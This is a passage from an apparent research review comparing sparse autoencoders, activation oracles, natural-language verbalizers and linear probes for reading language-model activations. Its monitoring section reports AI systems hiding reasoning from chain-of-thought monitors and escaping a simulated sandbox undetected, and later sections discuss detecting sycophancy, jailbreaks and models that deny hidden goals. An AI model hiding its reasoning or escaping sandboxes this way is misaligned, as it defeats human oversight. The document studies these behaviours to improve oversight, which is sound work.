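| NLA mentions Russian | 0.40 / 0.01 = 40 | 67% |
| Oracle answers "no" | 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14 | 0.7% |
| NLA doesn't mention Russian | 0.60 / 0.99 ≈ 0.61 | 2.9% |

At these rates, the NLA is much more useful than the oracle for raising a suspicion but less useful for dismissing one, because an NLA's failure to mention a property is poor evidence that the property is absent. The NLA's advantage in raising suspicions would shrink if it often mentioned languages at random.

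### Text as an interface

A description in English is also easier to use than a list of features. It can combine ideas freely, whereas an SAE is limited to the concepts in its dictionary. Descriptions are ordinary text, so a language model can search, group or summarise thousands of them. This suits auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model by themselves. Karvonen et al. and Fraser-Taliente et al. both gave their tools to such agents.

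Researchers can also test an NLA's description by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit references to mouse references and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two reconstructions and added it to the model's activation. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd text. A linear probe also gives a direction to add, but a researcher would need labelled examples of planned rhymes to find it.

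Like expressive probes, verbalizers are nonlinear and might read information that a linear probe misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. They also warn that a verbalizer can infer things from an activation and describe something that isn't in the activation, which is harder for a simple linear operation to do.

### Will scale make them better?

Some researchers expect verbalizers to outperform linear probes eventually, even if they don't now. Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable end-to-end interpretability*, argues for training an AI assistant with a great deal of data on a task, such as predicting the effect of an intervention, that it can do well only by learning something important about a neural network's internals. The assistant must also be able to communicate what it has learned to people, for example through the concept list in a predictive concept decoder.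 He expects such assistants to become superhuman at this narrow task, and appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computation have tended to overtake methods built on human insight.

The oracle experiments give some support for this. Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with oracles trained on one, two and all three kinds of data. The full mixture did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the other two the difference was within the margin of error. Because adding data also adds variety, they ran a further comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. Using 60 percent of them for context prediction, and correspondingly fewer for questions with labelled answers, improved most scores. Training on the full million examples improved them again. So variety and quantity both helped, at least up to a million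 examples.

Beyond that, the evidence is more mixed. An NLA's FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. But better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions much more useful. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 percent during reinforcement learning.

To test whether NLA training teaches a general skill, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned verbalizers from several stages of training into question-answering oracles. All of them did better than an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6, but more reinforcement learning did not consistently improve the results, and the version that had only had the warm start sometimes did best. Training on predicting earlier tokens often worked about as well and took much less compute. On one test, however, oracles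 trained this way on two or three million examples output guesses at the preceding text instead of answering the question.

Huang and colleagues also found a limit. More web text made their concepts easier to interpret and their decoder better at most tasks, but some of the gains levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. With enough data, a standard SAE that kept 50 active features had more interpretable concepts than their encoder. They suspect that the training objective is too easy and that a richer one could bring further gains. They may be right, but the scaling argument then depends on objectives that researchers still have to find. Linear probes are a weak comparison here because they have so little capacity to use extra data. A more relevant comparison is with expressive probes, which Hollinsworth and colleagues found also improve with more data and capacity.

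### The weakening of visible reasoning

Reading activations could also help developers catch reasoning that an AI agent doesn't write out. Developers often monitor an agent with a second language model that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. This works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

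*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

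In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, without its usual safeguards, refused to take part in 64 percent of the runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

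*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, concludes that chains of thought will continue to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. It uses a model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down, and its control over what it writes, as imperfect measures of how hard the model is to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

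These are reasons to read activations, but they do not favor verbalizers over probes in general. A probe can monitor for signs of an escape attempt whether or not the model writes out its reasoning, and it uses far less compute. The case for verbalizers is stronger where investigators used to learn something unexpected from the chain of thought. Someone who reads that a model plans to delete a log file does not need to have thought of log files beforehand. If the plan appears only in activations, a probe for deception might flag it, but an investigator would need a tool that produces descriptions to learn what the plan was.

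### What the training does not reward

Verbalizers can take over some of that role only if their answers are trustworthy, and neither training method rewards trustworthiness directly. An oracle learns to give the reference answer to each question. On yes-or-no questions, the loss pushes the probability of "yes" towards the right frequency, as it does for a linear probe, but only for the kinds of question in the training data, and auditors usually ask other kinds. An open-ended answer also doesn't show the auditor what probability the oracle gave it. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and they warn that it therefore often answers when its confidence is low.

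NLA training does even less to encourage admissions of ignorance. If the verbalizer writes that it can't tell what the activation contains, the reconstructor gets no useful information and can do little better than return an average activation. A confident guess at the right topic produces a closer reconstruction and earns a higher reward, even if its details are wrong. Descriptions by trained NLAs do contain false statements about the text. The reward doesn't require readable English either. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

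Explaining why a model behaved as it did is even harder. The reference answers for activation oracles come from system prompts, dataset labels and neighbouring text, so they describe what the model read but don't record why it did something. The NLA objective compares a description with an activation, but doesn't test whether the model used the information when it chose its response. A verbalizer may still learn to describe a model's reasons, since they affect its activations, but the training doesn't correct plausible explanations that are false.

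Huang and colleagues asked their decoder about 50 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B had refused. The model's own answers usually mentioned the user's safety. When the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts, which the researchers count as independent support. The same label also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on a lot of text unrelated to liability. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why a refusal occurred.

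Their other example has better support. The same model often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is evidence that the date concepts cause it. Steinhardt's proposal to train assistants on the results of interventions would reward explanations that pass this kind of test. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizers this way.

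## Whether sparse autoencoders detect known concepts better

Researchers were comparing SAEs with linear probes before activation oracles and NLAs existed, so there is more evidence about SAEs and the answer is clearer. When researchers can name a concept and label examples of it, a classifier on raw activations usually does at least as well as one on SAE features. Studies at OpenAI and at the interpretability company Goodfire found that SAE features did better on some tasks. The studies disagree partly because they combined evidence from many tokens in different ways and compared SAEs with baselines of different strengths.

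### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = f(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the two matrices W and the offsets b. The function f sets most entries of z to zero, and a feature is active if its entry is nonzero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If only two features are active, with values of 4 and 2.5, the reconstruction ĥ is 4 times the first direction plus 2.5 times the second, plus the offset.

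One common form of training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in z, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. A popular alternative drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma instead give each feature a threshold and set any value below it to zero.

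Sparsity makes sense because a single sentence involves only a few of the many concepts found in a large collection of text. The dictionary can therefore have many more features than the activation has entries. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 entries, while its largest SAEs have about a million features.

As with an NLA, leaving out a concept that accounts for very little of the variance barely increases a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the dictionary may have no feature for that concept.

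### Why SAE probes looked promising

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE features to help most where labelled data are poor. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, so it can easily overfit 50 examples. A probe on 16 SAE features has only 16 weights, which should make it less likely to memorise wrong labels, and each feature may already correspond to a meaningful concept. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind predicted that SAE probes would also do better on new kinds of text. They thought a dense probe, which puts a weight on every entry of the activation, would fit slight coincidences in the training data, while a probe on a few relevant features would not.

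There was also reason for doubt, because the labels are used to choose the 16 features as well as to fit their weights, and a handful of labels is too few to choose features reliably. Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features, each active on a random 2.5% of texts. With two positive and two negative examples, the chance that an irrelevant feature is active on both positives and neither negative is 0.025² × 0.975² ≈ 0.0006, so about ten irrelevant features would separate the examples perfectly.

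The SAE also usually discards information. Its encoder computes z from h alone, so z can't contain anything about the text that h lacks. But the encoder's thresholds are nonlinear, so a linear classifier on z can sometimes detect something that a linear classifier on h would miss. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, with test sets averaging 1,945 examples. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets, basketball players and places in Manhattan, and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each prompt they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best. They trained on up to 1,024 examples. In a preliminary comparison, dictionary size made little difference,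 but SAEs with more active features per token gave better probes, so they used the least sparse SAEs available in three dictionary sizes. They built probes on k = 16 features for easier interpretation and on k = 128 for higher accuracy.

The researchers used the quiver test where they could, comparing a set of ordinary methods with and without SAE probes. The test uses validation data to choose the best method, so it makes no sense when those data are misleading. When the labels were wrong or the text was of a new kind, they instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

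| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; balanced classes, up to 1,024 examples | Toolbox with and without SAE probes | Slightly worse with SAE probes |
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Toolbox with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 ratios, from 5 to 95 percent positive | Toolbox with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
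| Label noise | 11 levels, from 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression ahead |
| New kinds of text | 8 datasets, 300 altered test examples each | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression ahead |

Under standard conditions, the researchers selected an SAE probe based on validation scores on 14 of the 113 datasets. In the harder conditions they selected one on up to 40, still without a gain on average. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke such ties in favor of the SAE. Adding several SAE probes to the toolbox also increases the risk of selecting a bad one by chance. But the best SAE probe still did worse than the best ordinary method when the researchers compared the two directly, without the quiver test.

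They repeated the first four conditions on Llama-3.1-8B and again found that SAEs had no advantage on average, although SAEs did better on a few datasets. They also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

SAEs did show some of the resistance to bad labels that supporters hoped for on one dataset, CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature that is active on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of those sentences, such as "He will can go", really were ungrammatical. By a majority vote of three language models, 25 percent of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did better than a 128-feature SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. But across all the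 sentences, the three were about equally accurate by the language models' labels, so the single feature must have made more mistakes than the other two where the original label was right. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression most confidently disagreed with the labels.

### Finding the right feature

AxBench instead tests how well a single SAE feature detects the concept in its own label. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma SAE features, which might seem to favor SAEs. They tested two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. To make the test harder, some negative examples used a word connected with the concept in a different sense. The table gives the average AUROC for most of the methods.

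| Method | How it detects a concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Direction from the average negative to the average positive | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Direction fitted to labelled examples | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 |
| Prompting | A language model reads the text and rates the concept's presence | 0.929 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | The feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 |
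| Bag of words | Logistic regression on word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | The feature that is supposed to represent the concept | 0.695 |
| Principal component analysis | Main direction of variation among the positives | 0.652 |

The SAE scored 0.245 below the linear probe when the researchers relied on published feature labels to choose a feature. Using labelled examples to choose it instead recovered 0.222 of that gap, so most of the gap came from the feature labels, and the dictionaries usually contained a good feature for the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. However, choosing the feature with examples requires the same 144 labelled examples as the linear probe, which still scores 0.023 higher.

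A method using only word counts scored 0.914, so much of this benchmark can be solved from vocabulary. It provides little evidence about detecting concepts such as deception that may not be apparent from the wording.

The researchers also added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1 percent of the texts were positive. For this test they used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the detector flags). At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, adding the negatives lowered F1 from 0.908 to 0.675 for the linear probe and more sharply, from 0.765 to 0.281, for the SAE feature with the matching published label.

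### New kinds of text

A feature with a convincing label can detect an English phrase rather than the idea the label describes. In one of the altered datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlors had an AUROC above 0.99 on the English test set but 0.64 on French translations. The researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found the feature less active in all of them, and not active at all in French.

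Irrelevant features also made the SAE probes somewhat worse. On three datasets where these probes had done badly, the researchers had a language model rank each probe's features by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on altered text by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by altering the text, so the main problem was that the relevant features did not generalize to the altered text.

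Smith and colleagues tested the same idea on harmful requests, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless by adding an instruction, such as to count only the words in the request. The OOD examples came from other datasets and contained jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

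The linear probe was almost perfect even on the out-of-distribution examples. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes on five or more SAE features came close, but usually still did slightly worse than the linear probe. These SAE probes had also been nearly perfect on in-distribution data, so their performance fell more than the linear probe's when the data changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

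The researchers then checked whether flaws in their SAEs explained the SAE probes' weaker performance. The original training data contained no replies written by the chat model, so they trained the SAEs further on real conversations. The SAE probes improved but still did worse than the linear probe. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did slightly worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. However, the comparison slightly overstates the linear probe's advantage, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove the question-mark shortcut before training it. The team also cites work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

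### Evidence spread over many tokens

All the tests on the 113 datasets used the last token, which may retain little information about something that appeared early in a long text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biological misuse. They trained a classifier on each feature's highest value across all the tokens.

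Max pooling suits SAE features, because a high maximum means the feature's concept probably appeared somewhere in the text. It doesn't suit the individual entries of a raw activation, which have no special meaning. The highest values of two entries may come from different tokens, and together they represent nothing in particular. A comparison that max-pools both SAE features and raw activations therefore puts the raw activations at a disadvantage.

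Kantamneni and colleagues tested the effect of pooling across tokens on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary methods 2.2 percent of the time, while max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token methods 19.6 percent of the time. The researchers then added an attention probe, which pools raw activations, to the ordinary methods and used validation data to choose between last-token and pooled versions of both the SAE and ordinary probes. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent, which shows that much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage came from reading more tokens. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the last-token linear probe had an AUROC of 0.722 and the attention probe 0.812.

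Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found more favorable results for SAEs. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4o activations and an SAE with 512,000 features to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token linear probes on the first three tasks but did worse on film reviews when there were few labels. The researchers suspect that the last token already summarizes a review's sentiment and that the other tokens mostly add noise.

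These results are compatible with those of Kantamneni and colleagues, because the OpenAI study did not include an attention probe. It did include max pooling of raw activations, which predictably made the probes worse. Some test sets were also small. The harassment set had 149 positives and 373 negatives, which gives an AUROC near 0.9 a standard error of nearly 0.02, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

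When computation is available, Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing, which doesn't use an SAE. They add a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. To answer the question, the model has to bring the relevant information forward from earlier tokens, which makes it available to a probe on the last one. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels, and it did about as well as the SAE probes when labels were plentiful. Combining the two methods added little. Prompted probing requires an extra pass over the text, plus a short one for each question.

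Prompted probing also generalized better to new data. The researchers trained some probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They trained others on single messages and tested them on conversations. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, SAE probes did worse than last-token probes on new data in two of four tests, while prompted probes matched or beat last-token probes in all four.

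### Personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for SAEs. Goodfire sells interpretability, and Rakuten is a Japanese technology company that needed to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. To protect customers, Goodfire trained its detectors only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. It ran each message through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, only to get activations, and encoded those with an SAE with 32,768 features.

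On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, including an attention probe. They also lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real messages. When Goodfire prompted the same small model to find personal data, the model's F1 was 51 percent, compared with 96 percent for the SAE probe. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. But Goodfire also reports findings that count against SAEs. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, matched the SAE probe when detectors had to mark each item's exact boundaries and beat it when a partial match was enough. Probes on raw activations also did better than SAE probes on English-only data, at least in a test on synthetic messages.

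The choice of classifier may also have helped the SAE. Goodfire's SAE probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its main raw-activation probe used XGBoost, another tree method. Each split in a decision tree uses one input, which works well for SAE features but poorly for raw entries without individual meanings. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept the best classifier for each kind of input. The attention probe, which doesn't have this limitation, also did worse than the SAE probe.

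### Why the results differ

| Study | What the detector classifies | Strongest probe on unprompted raw activations | Change between training and test | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Whole texts | Attention probe, in the pooling test | None, or a new language or new names | Raw activations |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole texts | Difference-in-means | Harder negatives | Raw activations |
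| Smith and colleagues | Whole texts | Linear probe | New datasets and jailbreaks | Raw activations |
| Tillman and Mossing | Whole texts | Last-token linear probe | None, or a new language or format | SAE on familiar data, mixed on new data |
| Goodfire | Individual tokens | Attention probe | Synthetic to real messages | SAE |

A weak baseline can explain much of the OpenAI result, but not Rakuten's, where the detector had to judge every token separately and Goodfire included an attention probe. Goodfire suggests several possible causes but has not isolated any of them. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. Goodfire's dictionary was also smaller relative to the activation than most earlier ones, which may make the SAE less likely to split one concept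 among many features. This last explanation is the least convincing because Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size hardly mattered, though they tested this only on familiar data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about explaining the disagreement. They discuss another result favorable to SAEs, from Gallifant and colleagues, who compared SAE classifiers with last-token probes. Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both tried pooling SAE features, so Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that pooling alone can't explain why the two studies disagree. Finding the cause would require experiments that hold the model, data, labels and amount of tuning constant.

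Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the concept is known in advance. They see a better case for an SAE when researchers want to reuse one set of features for many questions, or when tests show that the SAE needs fewer resources or is more specific. They also warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that a concept is absent, because a specialised feature can take over part of a broader concept and leave the broader feature inactive on texts where it should be active.

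### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they test SAEs on the wrong tasks. In both probing and steering, the researcher supplies the concept. They argue that an SAE is more useful when the researcher is looking for the concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline. The researcher may already understand surprise but not know that it predicts clicks.

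Their first piece of evidence comes from Movva and colleagues, who trained an SAE on embeddings, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. They selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as engagement with news headlines, had a language model describe each one, and used the descriptions as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper, so this support is not independent. The result shows that SAEs can find patterns in a collection of texts, and such patterns are easier to check than claims about what a language model is computing.

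The other main example does concern a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method closely related to the SAE to study the "grab it" couplet on which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested their NLA. Right after the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, and changing these features confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also applied the method to the sum 36 + 59 and found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to collect labels for the second feature.

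An unreliable SAE feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. A feature for surprise that is inactive on half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the hypothesis that surprise predicts clicks. They can then test that hypothesis by labeling the headlines for surprise directly, without using the SAE.

Smith and colleagues criticize SAEs as detectors but are particularly interested in using them to investigate mysterious failures in models. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that scored an AUROC of 0.82 on a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, although it was active mainly on punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary linear probe also pointed to punctuation, so simpler methods can lead to such discoveries too. They still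 see a theoretical advantage for SAEs, because an SAE can break the broad pattern that best separates two classes into several features for an investigator to check one by one, while a linear probe reveals only the broad pattern.

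## Verbalizers and probes on the same detection task

Researchers have compared verbalizers with probes much less often than SAEs with probes. Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles and reported that they matched or beat the best earlier methods of reading activations on all four of their auditing tasks. But the strongest of those earlier methods used the logit lens, SAE features or differences between two models' activations, not a probe trained on labelled examples. Several studies from 2026 tried a verbalizer and a probe on the same task. They seldom gave the two methods the same activations and the same labels, so a higher score usually has more than one possible explanation.

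### Sycophancy and the habit of answering "No"

A model is sycophantic if it changes its answer to please the user. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested whether an oracle could detect this in Qwen3-32B. They used Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with people's moral judgments of them, and found about 200 prompts on which the model reliably changed its verdict from A to B when the user hinted at a preference. Their dataset had 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. In its chain of thought, the model argued for B without mentioning what the user wanted.

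The oracle, released by Karvonen and colleagues, read activations from the model's middle layer. The researchers asked it questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" It had an AUROC of 0.60 when given the activations of the whole response, but did little better than chance at most other positions. The post's summary gives an AUROC of about 0.55 for detecting sycophancy, while the body gives 0.55 for predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B. The two tasks have the same labels in this dataset because the sycophantic answer was always B. A dense probe on the same activations scored 0.77.

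This is weak evidence for the probe. Jakkli and colleagues scored it on the same examples they had trained it on, and they warn that 0.77 is probably too high because the probe may have memorised them. The test was also tiny. If each prompt supplied one response, the oracle's AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so its true value could easily be 0.50 or 0.77. Even a good score on new examples would not have shown that the probe detected the hint's influence on the answer. All the positives contained a hint and ended in B, so a probe could have separated the classes by detecting just the hint or the coming answer.

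Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a flaw in how people had been scoring the oracles. Oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a related sycophancy task, also based on Scruples, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC came from the logits, the raw scores that the oracle gives to each possible next word:

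s = logit("Yes") − logit("No").

The oracle answers "Yes" only when s is above zero. If s averages −2 on sycophantic responses and −4 on the others, the oracle will answer "No" nearly every time, even though s tends to be higher on the sycophantic ones. Moving the threshold recovers much of the lost accuracy, but finding the best threshold takes some labelled examples. If s is normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to an accuracy of about 75 percent at the best threshold on balanced data.

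Bauer and colleagues think this habit largely explains the near-chance results in the earlier post. That depends on how Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUROCs, which they don't describe. An AUROC based on s wouldn't be affected. One based on the oracle's written answers would be. Such answers give only a single point on the ROC curve, which common software joins to the corners with straight lines, giving an area of

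(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

An oracle that answers "Yes" on 15 percent of sycophantic responses and 5 percent of the others scores 0.55 by this formula, no matter how well s separates the two groups.

The oracle's 0.83 can't be compared directly with the probe's 0.77, because Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, used different examples and reported no probe score for the task. The number of activations the oracle receives can also change the result a lot. On another of their tasks, explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle's average grade was 1.26 out of 5 when it read one activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50. The conference abstract of the earlier work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, still concludes that the oracle can't reliably tell sycophantic responses from others.

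*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a much larger test, with 1,500 sycophancy examples built on Bauer and colleagues' scheme. It used a newer oracle for Qwen3.6-27B and scored it by token probabilities, so a tendency to answer "No" could not hide the signal. The oracle's AUROC averaged 0.796, well above chance, over five evaluations that also covered lies told under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. A more capable language model that read only the transcript, with no access to activations, did slightly better at 0.828, and asking Qwen about its own behavior gave 0.776. The study did not test a linear probe.

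### Training an oracle for one task

A linear probe is trained on examples of the question it has to answer, while an ordinary oracle may never have trained on that question. Bauer and colleagues removed this disadvantage by fine-tuning oracles on individual tasks from Ivanova and colleagues' testbed, such as predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning. The fine-tuned oracles matched linear probes quite consistently but never significantly outperformed them.

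This result bears more directly on whether verbalizers outperform probes than the sycophancy results do, because both kinds of detector had labels for the task. But Bauer and colleagues report it as practical advice and give no scores, so readers can't check how close the match was or whether a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* also calls the group's negative results preliminary.

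One explanation is that the probes had already extracted nearly all the relevant information. Let η(h) be the true probability that the property is present, given the activation h. No detector that sees only h can have a higher AUROC than one that ranks texts by η(h). If

log[η(h) / (1 − η(h))] = w·h + b

for some w and b, a well-fitted linear probe already gives this ranking, and an oracle reading the same activation can at most equal it.

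The limit on AUROC can be well below 1, especially when the task is to predict what a model will do next. Suppose half of the activations determine the outcome, with "yes" and "no" equally common, and the other half leave a 50% chance of each, decided when the model samples its next word. In a quarter of all positive-negative pairs, both activations are of the second kind, and a detector can rank only half of those pairs correctly on average. The best possible AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, whatever the detector's size.

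The other explanation is that the oracles had too little training, or the wrong kind, to use information that a linear probe misses. Further experiments could distinguish between the two explanations.

| Change to the experiment | If information is the limit | If training is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled examples | The oracle stays level with the probe | The oracle overtakes the probe |
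| An expressive probe on the same activations | It also stays level with the linear probe | It may overtake the linear probe |
| Activations from more layers and tokens | Both detectors can improve | The oracle gains little until its training improves |

Bauer and colleagues' other observations don't settle the matter. When a training task helped their oracles, most of the benefit appeared in the first 10 percent of training, which suggests that longer runs would not have changed much. But changing the learning rate or the size of the LoRA adapter could destabilise training, and further training on which answers were better often made the oracle's outputs collapse into a narrow range. A better general training recipe raised the oracle's average score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, so the original oracles had room to improve. However, they did not compare oracles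 with probes on most of that benchmark's tasks.

More training can even make an oracle miss information that is plainly in its input. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked the oracles to name the word. The results below are for copies that gave clues willingly and had been trained only on the game.

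| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

An oracle trained on a particular model became worse at reading that model. A plausible reason is that the secret word left a trace in all of the training activations, whatever the right answer to the question was, so the oracle learned to ignore that trace. Every oracle had more trouble with copies trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between the oracles were smaller on these copies.

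Linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly from the copies' activations. The comparison favors the probes, which only had to choose among five known words, while the oracle had to produce the word unaided. Bersia and Gaintseva also note that activations from the same copy appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could have recognized the copy rather than the word. But the word could also be decoded from the oracle's own activations when the oracle failed to output it. In this case the oracle's training limited its performance, at least on a task that required it to name the answer.

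### Denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the comparison most favorable to a verbalizer. They used eight model organisms based on Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them made by AISI. Each has a hidden behavior and denies it when asked. One answers math questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and another gives advice tailored to a woman while denying any assumption about the user's gender. The detectors had to distinguish these false denials from honest ones, in which the same organism said it didn't have another organism's goal.

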